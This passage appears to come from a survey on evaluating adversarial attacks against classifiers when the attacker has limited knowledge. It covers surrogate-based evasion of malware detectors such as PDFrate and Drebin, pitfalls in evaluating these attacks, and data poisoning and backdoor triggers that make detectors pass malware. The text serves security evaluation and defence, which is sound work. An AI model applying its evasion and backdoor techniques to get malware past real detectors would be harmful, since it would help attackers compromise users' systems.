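The difference comes from how the attacker could spread the changes. In one tree from the digit experiment, a node classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the tree's answer. An attack that alters almost every pixel is likely to cross at least one such threshold in every tree. An attack that adds 30 of 5,000 features will leave many trees untouched. (An error near 50% is also what a forest would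 produce if the changes pushed every image towards the same digit, so the attacks may have disrupted the forests without steering them very precisely.)

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* shows that a random forest's resistance to attack can be hard to interpret. The researchers had 6,635 Flash files, a third of them malicious, and trained their detectors on half. They could attack the SVMs directly, but the forest had no gradient, so they trained an RBF SVM on the forest's own training data as a surrogate. With thresholds set so that each detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, the SVMs detected none of the malicious files after 100 changes to each, while the forest still detected 40%.

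The forest may have seemed more secure only because the SVM approximated it poorly, so the researchers do not conclude that it was. The two detectors had similar accuracy on ordinary files, which shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. The comparison also gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the SVMs but only limited knowledge of the forest, so it cannot separate the effect of the classifier type from the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

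An evaluator in this position should also attack the forest with a method designed for trees. If that attack succeeds, the 40% reflected a weak surrogate. If it fails too, there is much stronger evidence that the forest is robust.

### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training, the defence tested on the deepfake detectors, can also change how useful a classifier is to an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones as surrogates.

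They trained four small network designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both ways. They then attacked 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the attacked photographs, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
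|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, especially adversarially trained ones. The paper gives accuracies of 59%, 64% and 68% on unmodified photographs for three of these adversarially trained targets, which provides a rough baseline. A defender who tested such a model only with ordinary surrogates would see its accuracy fall to around 48% and might think the defence had worked fairly well. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the model's accuracy would fall to 13%.

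Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on the shapes of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on texture and background. Different networks would share these shape features, so an attack that targets the features would transfer. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced a few example classifications. The maps make the explanation plausible but don't test it. The result also fits the 2019 finding that attacks transfer better from smoother surrogates, although they didn't measure gradient alignment or loss variability.

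The defence in this experiment was mild. The networks were trained on changes of at most 2 out of 255, and the attack was eight times larger, so stronger adversarial training might give different results. The surrogates and targets also learned from the same photographs. We don't know whether adversarially trained malware detectors would make better surrogates, but an evaluator could test this with little extra work by adding one to the set.

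### Spending a few queries on labels

If the target answers queries, the attacker can train the surrogate on the target's labels, so that it also copies the target's mistakes. But queries may cost money or attract attention, and each one used to get a label leaves one fewer for trying out an attack. In *AMEBA*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021) gave an attacker 1,000 queries and used an algorithm to divide them between labelling and attacks. The attacker began with a linear SVM trained on 100 labels from the target. Before each further query, the algorithm compared how often labelling had improved the surrogate with how often attacks had fooled the target. It tended to choose whichever had the better record, with some randomness so that it kept testing the other.

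For a random forest that classified email as spam or legitimate, this produced 395 successful attacks at the smaller of two permitted distances. The researchers also tried fifteen fixed plans, which spent 100 to 800 queries on labels and the rest on attacks. The best produced 245. On a wine dataset the advantage was much smaller, 241 to 230, though a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which fixed plan was best. The email counts include legitimate emails that the attack made look like spam, so they overstate how much spam would have got through.

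A larger share of attacks generally transferred when the attacker used more queries to get labels. The adaptive attack made more attempts, but a smaller share of them transferred. Against the forest, 78% of its attacks transferred at the smaller distance, compared with 89% for the best fixed plan.

Only 66% of the adaptive attack's attempts transferred to logistic regression, even though it is linear like the surrogate and a forest isn't. Calzavara and colleagues found this counter-intuitive, but the digit experiments had a similar pattern. There too, the attacker made small changes to many features at once, and the forests were easier to fool than the linear classifiers.

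## Measuring the result: the PDFrate evaluation

A transfer attack's success depends on how much the attacker may change each file and how many false alarms the defender will accept. A single success rate leaves out both, so an evaluator should report detection at several attack strengths and compare several attackers under the same conditions.

### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots the detection rate against the amount of change the attacker may make. The table gives hypothetical curves for one malware detector and three attackers, each of whom can add features to a malicious file.

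| Additions per file | Detection, random additions | Detection, attack on a surrogate | Detection, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% | 55% |
| 10 | 93% | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 91% | 35% | 5% |

The first row is the unattacked baseline, in which the detector misses 5% of the malware. The evaluator shouldn't credit the attacker with those errors. With ten additions, random changes lower detection by 2 percentage points, the surrogate attack by 35 and the perfect-knowledge attack by 75. The surrogate attack needs ten additions to lower detection nearly as much as the perfect-knowledge attack does with five, so the missing knowledge roughly doubles the number of additions the attacker needs.

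Biggio, Fumera and Roli used such curves to compare eight linear spam filters, built from two algorithms and four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge and could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words per email. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well, so a designer could have chosen any of them based on ordinary performance. Under attack, all eight eventually failed completely, some after about 30 changed words per email and others only after about 50.

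### False alarms

A detector that flags every file has a perfect detection rate, so the rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files wrongly flagged. The simplest solution is to set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of harmless files, such as 0.5%, and keep it there throughout the attack. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the attacked files gives the defender information that a real defender wouldn't have.

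Another option is to report results for every threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Biggio, Fumera and Roli measured the area under this curve for false-positive rates between 0 and 10%, because blocking legitimate mail does much more harm than letting spam through. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.005. Their filters' scores eventually fell to zero, which means the filters caught no spam even at a threshold that blocked a tenth of the legitimate mail.

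### Success on the surrogate and on the target

An evaluator should report how many files fool the surrogate, how many fool the target, and the denominator of each percentage. In the Windows malware experiment by Boutsikas and colleagues, 8.78% of the files that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. These files made up 4.6% of all the malware, so a reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate the danger.

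Small test sets also add uncertainty. If an attack gets half of 100 files past a detector, the standard error of that rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. This doesn't include the variation between random draws of training data, which the evaluator should report separately because a larger test set doesn't reduce it. When two attacks are tested on the same 100 files, comparing them file by file is usually more precise than comparing their overall percentages, because some files are harder to disguise whatever the attack.

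### The attack on PDFrate

PDFrate was an online service that scored uploaded PDFs with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov attacked it in 2014 and described their study as the first empirical security evaluation of a deployed learning-based system. They chose the one of PDFrate's three classifier versions that was trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files from Contagio. That dataset was public and didn't change, so they could simulate attackers with and without access to it.

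PDFrate used 202 features, including file size, the length of the author's name and the number of fonts. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own extractor for the 135 that were documented and checked it partly against the information PDFrate displayed about test files. They could modify 68 features, 33 of which they could only increase. To modify them, they added content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate's extractor reads. An independent analysis service confirmed that the modified files were still malicious.

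The attacks started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had been trained on, which made evasion harder. Before the attacks, 97 of them had a score of 100%.

The PDFrate evaluation simulated the four scenarios in which the attacker has high feature knowledge. In the scenario names, T means that the attacker knows the training data, and C means that the attacker knows the type of classifier. An attacker without the training data used a surrogate set of the same size, made up of malware uploaded to the scanning service VirusTotal in March 2012 and harmless PDFs found through web searches. An attacker who didn't know the type of classifier used an RBF SVM instead of a random forest.

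The evaluation used two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker copied as many feature values as possible from a harmless file into a malicious one. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious file and submitted only the version that scored best on the surrogate classifier. The gradient attack, which lowers the surrogate's score while keeping the file close to harmless examples, worked only with the SVM.

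| Scenario | Attacker's training data | Attacker's classifier | Median PDFrate score, mimicry | Median PDFrate score, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Surrogate | SVM | 42% | 34% |
| FC | Surrogate | Random forest | 37% | Not possible |
| FT | Original | SVM | Between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| FTC | Original | Random forest | 28% | Not possible |

#### Scores and detection rates

PDFrate's developers had published no threshold, so a median score of 28% doesn't mean that half the files evaded detection. If harmless files usually scored close to zero, a defender could set the threshold at 20% and catch many of the modified files. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have evaded detection in every attack except mimicry in scenario F.

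Šrndić and Laskov therefore also computed ROC curves, using 1,051 harmless files that PDFrate hadn't been trained on. At false-positive rates below 0.5%, the attacks reduced detection sharply. They report that mimicry in scenario FTC caused a 7% false-positive rate, which presumably means the defender would have to flag about 74 of the harmless files to catch all the malicious ones. The curves are less reliable at the low rates a real service would need, because 0.5% of 1,051 is only about five files.

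The study doesn't include a security evaluation curve for these attacks, because the attacker could change all 68 features at once. The gradient attack changed about 45 of them in almost every file. We therefore don't know how well PDFrate would have performed against an attacker who could change only five or ten features.

#### The value of more knowledge

Going from scenario F to FTC improved the mimicry attack by 14 points. But the best attack with the least knowledge was only 6 points behind the best attack with the most knowledge. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing some of the features helps an attacker more than researchers had thought, and that knowing the training data and type of classifier is useful but not crucial.

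The conclusion is plausible, but the 6-point gap may understate the value of knowledge. The attacker in scenario FTC had a local copy of the random forest but attacked it only by mimicry, which was the weaker attack on the SVM. A method designed for decision trees might have done better. The attacker also still didn't know 67 features, so scenario FTC wasn't a perfect-knowledge baseline.

The researchers scaled the features using averages and standard deviations from Contagio, apparently in every scenario, including scenario F, where the attacker had the least knowledge and wasn't supposed to have that dataset. The leak probably helped the attacker only a little, and it's easy to avoid by computing the scaling from the attacker's own files.

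### How the surrogate data misled the attacker

An attacker who can't query the target has to judge an attack by its effect on the surrogate. Šrndić and Laskov compared the scores from the attacker's local random forest with those from PDFrate for the same modified files.

| Attacker's training data | Median score on the local forest | Median score on PDFrate |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 18% | 37% |
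| Original | 29% | 28% |

The attacker with surrogate data would have believed their attack was the better one, when it was worse. Some optimism is natural, because the attacker keeps whichever of 30 versions scores lowest on the local forest. But the attacker with the original data chose the same way and still predicted PDFrate's median almost exactly, so most of the error probably came from the surrogate data. The close match is surprising because the local forest lacked a third of PDFrate's features.

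The attacker could not have learned from the surrogate data alone that a classifier trained on it would do poorly on Contagio. An SVM trained on the surrogate data reached 99.5% accuracy in cross-validation, where the classifier is repeatedly tested on files held out of its training data. On Contagio, the same SVM was right only 61% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. In the reverse test, an SVM trained on Contagio classified 98.5% of the surrogate data correctly. Šrndić and Laskov don't explain the difference, but it may have arisen because the surrogate malware came from less than three weeks of uploads and covered fewer kinds of attack.

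The SVM's poor accuracy also made the gradient attack look more effective than it was. The SVM had classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before the attack. Afterward, all 100 were far on the harmless side of its decision boundary, but PDFrate still gave the median file a maliciousness score of 34%.

Even so, the attack worked nearly as well as the one based on the original data, which reached 29%. The SVM performed close to chance on the target's data, so it can't have approximated PDFrate's boundary well. Much of the attack's success may have come from the term that pulled files towards harmless examples, since those examples were real PDFs regardless of how the SVM classified them. An evaluator could test this by running the attack without that term.

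### Feature space and problem space

Both attacks on PDFrate began in feature space, the set of vectors that a classifier can receive. The researchers then converted the resulting vectors into files, which belong to problem space, the set of real objects that the attacker has to produce. The files' feature vectors rarely matched exactly the vectors the attacks had computed.

In one example, the gradient attack produced a feature vector with a file size of −426,760 bytes and an author name that had length zero yet contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The finished file was 26,782 bytes and had an 11-character author name. The attack still worked on PDFrate because the features of the converted files stayed close enough to the target vectors.

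#### Benign random noise

Another attack worked on feature vectors but failed on files. PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou, had tested their detector against "benign random noise". In malicious files' vectors, they replaced the values of the six features that mattered most to the random forest with random values typical of harmless files. Detection fell severely, but it was restored when they added similarly altered vectors, labeled as malicious, to the training data.

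Šrndić and Laskov repeated the attack with the ten most important features, changing from one to all ten of them. On vectors their results were close to the original ones. When they made the corresponding changes to real files, the attack had some effect with one or two features and was otherwise ineffective. They could modify only five of the ten features, and each change altered others as a side effect. (They write that these side effects moved the files towards the harmless class. That would have helped the attack, so they probably meant the malicious class.)

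The vector test had also given the defender false confidence. A classifier trained to resist benign random noise fell below 10% accuracy under the mimicry attack. When the researchers trained it on examples of mimicry instead, it resisted mimicry. The defence worked only when the defender had anticipated the attack, and testing on vectors had led the defender to prepare for one that was impractical on files.

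#### Side effects and other constraints

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of this gap. Let z be a real object, such as an app, and φ the extractor that turns it into a vector x. An attack in feature space finds a helpful change δ. When the attacker edits the real object to produce z′, the classifier receives

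φ(z′) = x + δ + η,

where η contains the side effects, the extra changes needed to keep the object valid. If the attacker adds a function call to an app, for example, the call may need parameters and supporting code that have features of their own.

The side effects can raise or lower the score. Suppose the toy PDF detector, which subtracts 0.5 for each comment, also adds 1 for each new page, and that a page has room for only ten comments. Eleven comments should bring the malicious file from 5 to −0.5, but the eleventh needs a new page, so the real file scores 0.5 and the detector flags it. With fourteen comments, the score would be −1 even with the new page, so a margin also protects the attacker against side effects.

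Pierazzi and colleagues list four things to specify for any attack on real objects:

- The changes available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it.
- The behaviour that must survive. Equivalence between programs is generally undecidable, so the evaluator has to choose a set of tests.
- Plausibility, meaning that the object should look normal to a person who inspects it.
- Resistance to preprocessing, such as a tool that deletes unused code before the classifier sees the app.

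They prove that an attack can succeed in problem space only if one succeeds in feature space, provided that the feature-space limits allow everything the attacker could really do. Success in feature space isn't sufficient, because there may be no valid object with the required feature vector. It would be sufficient if the attacker could set every feature to any permitted value. This is roughly true of pixels in a digital image, so the distinction matters less for image classifiers.

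If a vector attack with realistic limits fails even at its strongest, the evaluator has good evidence that the corresponding file attack would fail too. If the vector attack succeeds, the evaluator still has to build the files. Some attackers can build them. Pierazzi and colleagues built an automatic perfect-knowledge attack on Drebin that took a few minutes on average to produce each modified app.

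#### Training on vectors and on files

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, measured how well vector edits stand in for real attacks. They retrained PDF detectors either on edited vectors or on files from EvadeML. This program repeatedly mutates a malicious PDF, checks in an isolated environment that it still behaves maliciously, and uses the target's scores to choose the next mutations. They then attacked each detector with EvadeML, starting from 100 other malicious files. The table gives the percentage of files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector, so higher is better for the defender.

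| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on vector edits | Retrained on real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 60% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 99% |
| PDFrate copy, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFrate copy, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

SL2013 is the detector that Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 as very hard to evade, and Hidost is its successor. Both check whether particular paths occur in a PDF's internal structure. For these detectors, edits to feature vectors were a poor substitute for real attacks. When the researchers penalized changes to some of SL2013's features more than others, retraining on the edited vectors left it with only 10% robustness, less than it had before retraining.

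The PDFrate copies were SVMs trained on the 135 documented features. Retraining the numerical version on vector edits protected it as well as retraining on real files did, although the retrained detector caught less ordinary malware at low false-positive rates. Vector edits can therefore give the right answer, but an evaluator can't know whether they do without testing some real files. The result for yes-or-no features is specific to EvadeML, and another attack might do better.

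Tong and colleagues found an easier remedy for the poor results. They identified conserved features, which stay essentially the same in successful attacks on real files, probably because the malware needs them to function. Forbidding the simulated attacker to change these features in the vectors closed most of the gap. An evaluator who can't build thousands of files could build a few dozen, see which features never change, and keep those fixed in the larger experiment.

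### Evaluation errors

Many of the errors that distort a limited-knowledge test leave visible signs in the results.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Counting mistakes that the target already made | The attack "succeeds" on files that nobody has changed |
| Measuring success only on the surrogate | Success is nearly perfect, but there is no result for the target |
| Letting the defender's data reach the attacker | The attacker's feature list or scaling comes from the target's training set |
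| Stopping as soon as the surrogate is fooled | Success on the target is still rising when the attack ends |
| Comparing attackers who have different resources | The new attack has surrogates or queries that the old one lacks |
| Testing only easy cases | Every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time |
| Allowing very large changes | Random changes of the same size work almost as well |
| Editing vectors without building files | Vectors contain impossible values, or success disappears when the extractor measures a real file |
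| Making a programming mistake | Other researchers get a different result from the same design |

EvadeML's developers reported that it evaded SL2013 with all 500 of their malicious files. But Tong and colleagues found a small error in the software and could reproduce a success rate of only about 84%.

#### Weak attacks and unfair comparisons

*SoK* tests several of these errors on image classifiers. Researchers often run every attack for the same number of steps, typically 10, or 40 when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. One attack fooled the classifier on fewer than 20% of the images at first and nearly 80% after enough steps. Using the same number of steps can also be unfair because some attacks take twice as long per step as others. When *SoK* instead gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of images, the ranking changed.

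The attacker could not use success on the surrogate to decide when to stop, because it reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and kept rising afterward. Running the attack longer did not always help. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps even though the attack continued to improve against the surrogate.

The survey recommends running attacks until success levels off, which is a good way to find out how vulnerable the target is. But an outsider can't see the target's results, so an evaluator who reports the peak success rate against the target has given the attacker a form of feedback. To estimate what an outsider could do, the evaluator should choose a stopping rule in advance, perhaps by practising on a separate model, and report the result it gives alongside the peak.

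The same survey shows how an unfair baseline can make a new attack look better than it is. An attack called ODS-RGF used four surrogates to guide its queries and needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used none. The researchers then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They tried a transfer attack first and queried the target only for the images that didn't transfer. With this change, Square Attack succeeded every time with an average of 117 queries, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time and needed 1,242.

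These experiments covered only image classifiers, and the survey says there is little evidence that their rankings would hold for malware. The faults in the method could occur in either field.

#### Stricter transfer tests

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) criticised the usual way of testing whether attacks transfer without queries to the target. Many image experiments count any wrong label as a success and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. Changes of that size can damage the picture enough to confuse many classifiers, even if the surrogate and the target share no particular weakness.

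Awad and colleagues used this limit when they compared surrogates. Adversarially trained and ordinary surrogates had the same limit, so damage to the pictures can't easily explain why the adversarially trained ones did better. But it may account for some of the accuracy that the targets lost in every case.

Wang and colleagues also found that attacks often transferred poorly between an ordinary and a robust model with the same architecture, and better between robust models with different architectures. They therefore question the common view that attacks transfer because the surrogate and target have similar architectures. Architecture had looked like the most important factor in the *DUMB* experiments, but those comparisons didn't include adversarially trained models.

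They propose four controls:

- Limit changes to 4 out of 255 as the main test.
- Ask for a specific wrong label, which random damage is unlikely to produce.
- Test transfer between ordinary and robust models with the same architecture.
- Attack only inputs that every model in the comparison gets right beforehand.

They also divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of an attacker with full access to the same target. For the single-surrogate attack on the file router in Gmail, the ratio is 35/90, or 0.39. If full access to a more robust target succeeded only 25% of the time and a surrogate attack succeeded 20% of the time, the ratio would be 0.8. The second surrogate would be the better substitute, despite its lower raw success rate. The ratio is reliable only if the full-access attack is strong, because a weak one inflates it. It can't be calculated for the PDFrate study, which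 had no full-access result.

Attacks still transferred under the stricter rules. Wang and colleagues tested defences that clean an image before classifying it. A simple attack prepared on one defence succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, while changing pixel values by at most 4 out of 255. However, the surrogate and target used the same classifier and differed only in the cleaning step. An attacker who also had to approximate the classifier might do worse.

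An evaluator could easily apply the first and last controls to malware detectors by limiting the number of added features and leaving out files that any of the classifiers gets wrong. Asking for a specific wrong label adds nothing when there are only two classes. To check for general damage, the evaluator could instead make the same number of random additions to each malicious file and subtract the share that gets past the target from the attack's success rate.

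## Poisoning attacks with limited knowledge

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to the training data, and the defender then trains a new classifier on those examples and many others that the attacker may never have seen. An attacker with limited knowledge therefore has to predict the result of training on someone else's data, whereas an evasion attack only has to fool a classifier that already exists.

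Let P be the poisoned examples. The attacker splits the surrogate data into a training set D̂ and a validation set V̂. In a simplified version of the formula that Muñoz-González and colleagues use, the attacker chooses P to

maximise E(V̂, ŵ), where ŵ = arg min J(D̂ ∪ P, w).

Here w denotes the classifier's parameters, J is the quantity the learning algorithm minimises, and E measures the errors on the validation set. The formula has two levels because every choice of P produces a different trained classifier. The inner level trains the surrogate on D̂ ∪ P, and the outer level selects the P that maximises the trained surrogate's errors on V̂. The defender trains on D ∪ P instead, so the attack transfers only if P also increases that classifier's errors.

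The size of the surrogate set affects poisoning in a way that it doesn't affect evasion, because the effect of poisoned examples depends on their share of the training data. Ten poisoned emails make up 9% of the training data if the attacker has 100 other emails, but only 0.1% if the defender has 10,000. An attacker who doesn't allow for this difference will overestimate the damage.

### Surrogate data

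Some detectors start with a long list of features and keep only the most informative ones. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested whether poisoning could interfere with that choice in three linear methods. LASSO sets many weights to zero and so keeps few features, ridge regression spreads the weight over more features, and the elastic net is a compromise between them.

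The data consisted of about 6,000 malicious PDFs from Contagio and as many harmless ones from the web, each described by counts of 114 keywords. Each target classifier was trained on 300 files. The limited-knowledge attacker had a different 300 files from the same collection and knew the keywords and the method.

When poisoned examples made up 20% of the training set, LASSO's error rate rose from 2% to 20%, and the other methods did slightly better. Copying random training files and reversing their labels did much less damage. Attackers who had only surrogate data did about as much damage as attackers who had the real training data.

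They also compared the top 30 features before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which is about eight features for two random sets of 30 from 114. When less than 5% of the training data was poisoned, LASSO's choice of features was already almost random. Ridge regression's choice was more stable, possibly because it spreads its weights more evenly, which gives each training example less influence.

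The surrogate set was as large as the target's and came from the same source, so the study doesn't show what would happen with independently collected files.

### Surrogate learners

Muñoz-González and colleagues define attacks with surrogate data, but they tested only surrogate learners. The attacker had the target's exact training set of 100 examples and could add up to 20 more. One dataset contained 4,601 emails, and another 530 ransomware programs and 549 harmless ones. They tested two linear classifiers (logistic regression and Adaline) and a small neural network.

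On the emails, an attacker with perfect knowledge who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error rate to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the network. Examples prepared on one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other and had a smaller but noticeable effect on the network. Examples prepared on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

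The researchers also poisoned classifiers of handwritten digits. Less than 6% poisoning almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression. In an attack aimed only at 8s, less than 4% poisoning raised the error on that digit from about 20% to 50%.

A larger neural network was harder to poison. In a test with three digits, 10 poisoned images among 1,000 ordinary ones barely changed its error but raised logistic regression's from 2% to 4.3%. Examples prepared on logistic regression had no effect on the network, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the network had also resisted the attack designed for it.

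### StingRay

In both studies the attacker chose the labels of the poisoned examples, which a malware author usually can't do. Suciu and colleagues designed an attack called StingRay that works without control over labels. It is meant to make the classifier misclassify one particular example while leaving its other decisions almost unchanged.

An attacker targeting Drebin, for example, adds some of a malicious app's features to harmless apps. A detector trained on these apps may learn to treat those features as harmless and let the unmodified malicious app through.

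This works only if the modified apps keep their harmless labels. The researchers built 19,632 modified apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. VirusTotal still labeled the original app harmless for 11,847 of them, and 89% of these kept that label after modification.

Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay with perfect knowledge on four applications.

| Application | Classifier | Average number of poisoned examples | Success rate |
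|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs (CIFAR-10) | Neural network | 16 | 70% |
| Detecting Android malware (Drebin) | Linear SVM | 77 | 50% |
| Predicting which vulnerabilities criminals will exploit | Linear SVM | 7 | 6% |
| Predicting data breaches | Random forest | 18 | 34% |

StingRay rarely fooled the vulnerability predictor because the attacker could post tweets but couldn't edit the vulnerability databases. Its 34% success rate against the breach predictor is an average of two scenarios. The attacker succeeded 5% of the time when they could influence only a limited number of the features that track an organisation's record over time, and 63% of the time in the other scenario.

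The researchers also tried existing defences against poisoning. The most effective defence on Drebin corrected 15% of the errors StingRay caused. One defence corrected 40% of the errors on the vulnerability predictor, but reduced the predictor's ordinary performance by a third.

### Reducing each kind of knowledge

Suciu and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge and control on two of the applications, and did the same for an older evasion attack on handwritten digits. The table shows the share of all attacks that fooled the target. For StingRay, it counts only attacks that also worked on the surrogate, since the attacker would abandon the others. Cells with several numbers show results for different versions of the same restriction.

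| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | StingRay, photographs | StingRay, Drebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some features | 3%, 7% | 63%, 71% | 3%, 12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10%, 20% | 65%, 67% | 33%, 35% |
| Some training examples | 18% | 68% | 27% |
| Some or all training examples, with similar ones in their place | 18%, 19% | 62%, 69% | 21%, 29% |
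| Control over some features | 4%, 34%, 80% | 70%, 71%, 78% | 32% |

#### Drebin

Unknown features reduced StingRay's success most on Drebin. It succeeded 3% of the time when the attacker knew 20% of the features and 12% when they knew 60%. More than three quarters of the attacks worked on the surrogate, so the attacker would not have expected such low success rates.

An attacker with a tenth of the training apps succeeded 27% of the time. The success rate may have been lower partly because the attacker stopped adding poisoned apps too early. Successful attacks on this smaller surrogate used 57 poisoned apps on average, compared with 77 for the attacker who had all the data, although the budget allowed 425.

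An attacker who knew that Drebin used an SVM but didn't know the SVM's settings succeeded 35% of the time. If this attacker had released every attack, including those that failed on the surrogate, the rate would have been 48%, almost as high as with perfect knowledge. Most of the drop in success therefore came from the attacker misjudging which attacks would work.

Limiting the attacker to features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 32%. Also reducing the training data to 8,514 apps lowered it to 16%.

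#### Photographs and digits

On photographs, StingRay's success rate hardly depended on what the attacker knew. Even when the attacker had perfect knowledge, 78% of attacks worked on the attacker's copy of the classifier but only 70% worked on the target, because the order in which the software processed training examples varied.

According to the paper, an attacker missing 66% of the pixels did better than one missing 39%. As in the evasion experiment, these figures are probably the percentages of pixels the attacker could see, which would mean the attacker who saw more did better.

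The evasion attack transferred much less well. Suciu and colleagues conclude that success falls sharply when the attacker has fewer of the target's training examples and that, contrary to earlier claims, it also depends on architecture. They suggest that an earlier study reported over 80% transfer because its method of building the attacker's training set produced a closer copy of the target.

As with the evasion results for missing pixels, much of the drop from 80% to 18% could come from attacking a separate network rather than from missing data.

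### Backdoors in malware detectors

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a classifier respond to a trigger, a particular combination of feature values. The attacker puts the trigger in harmless training files and later adds it to malware, so that the detector mistakes the malware for a harmless file. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tests this with an attacker who does not control the labels.

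The main experiments used 600,000 Windows programs with 2,351 features each. The table shows how often a detector based on decision trees caught malware carrying the trigger after the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training set. Before the attack, the detector caught all of this malware.

| Restriction on the attacker | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | Under 3% |
| No access to the model, neural network as surrogate | About 18% |
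| Only 17 features to change | 56% |
| 17 features, no access to the model | 55% |
| 17 features, trigger chosen to resemble harmless files | 83% |
| The same, with no access to the model and 20% of the training data | About 89% |

In a separate test where the attacker knew the type of model, using 20% of the training data instead of all of it changed the result by only about 4 percentage points.

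Limiting which features the attacker could change weakened the attack much more than limiting what the attacker knew. The researchers allowed changes to only 17 features because most of the others are hard to set directly or depend on each other. They describe the loss in effectiveness as slight, but in their results detection rose from under 3% to 56%. Poisoning 2% of the data offset most of that increase.

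The choice of trigger explains most of the result in the last row, and the attacker's very limited knowledge explains less. With that trigger, even an attacker with full knowledge left detection at 83%, so the missing knowledge raised detection by only about 6 points. An attacker might still prefer this trigger because it's hard to find. A defence that removed all 6,000 poisoned files in other attacks removed only 204 of the files with this trigger.

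The backdoors also worked on other file types. Poisoning 1.5% of the training data reduced a PDF detector's accuracy on malware with the trigger to 21% on average. On Drebin, the attacker used a surrogate with only 991 of the roughly 545,000 features and reduced accuracy to 43% by poisoning 2% of the data.

StingRay failed on the same dataset with over 100,000 known features, so the number of known features alone doesn't determine success. Severi and colleagues selected the 991 features from the full set, and a backdoor attacker can build the trigger from whichever features they know. The attacker knew the feature space in all of Severi and colleagues' scenarios, which the paper lists as a limitation.

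### Work from 2025 and 2026

In recent studies, the poisoner still knows a lot. The backdoor attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) doesn't know the target's architecture or training procedure, but has the entire clean training set and can change labels. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) chooses its triggers using the original training data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves partial knowledge to future work. The 2018 StingRay experiments therefore still seem to be the main direct evidence on poisoning with unknown features.

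*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* considers a defender who keeps the initial training set and adds only the new files that differ most from earlier data. A poisoned file can do harm only if the defender selects it, so the attacker also has to predict which files the defender will choose.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of averaging success over random targets, because some targets are much harder to poison than others. The criticism also applies to StingRay. Most of its failures on Drebin occurred when the attacker ran out of poisoned apps, which suggests that some malicious apps were too far from the decision boundary. Missing knowledge may matter little for easy targets but a lot for hard ones, and an average would hide the difference.

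### Poisoning and evasion compared

Unknown features seem to hurt targeted poisoning more than evasion on Drebin. StingRay succeeded 12% of the time with 60% of the features. In Abaid and colleagues' study, the evasion attackers guessed the features and still got at least 88% of the malware past a linear SVM.

A likely reason is that StingRay leaves the malicious app unchanged. Suppose the app has ten suspicious features worth 1 point each, and the detector flags anything that scores 5 or more. If the attacker knows four of these features and poisoning removes their weight, the app still scores 6. An evasion attacker who doesn't know the other six can add harmless features worth −6 points in total and bring the score down to 4. The comparison is rough, because the evasion attackers had guessed two complete categories of Drebin's features.

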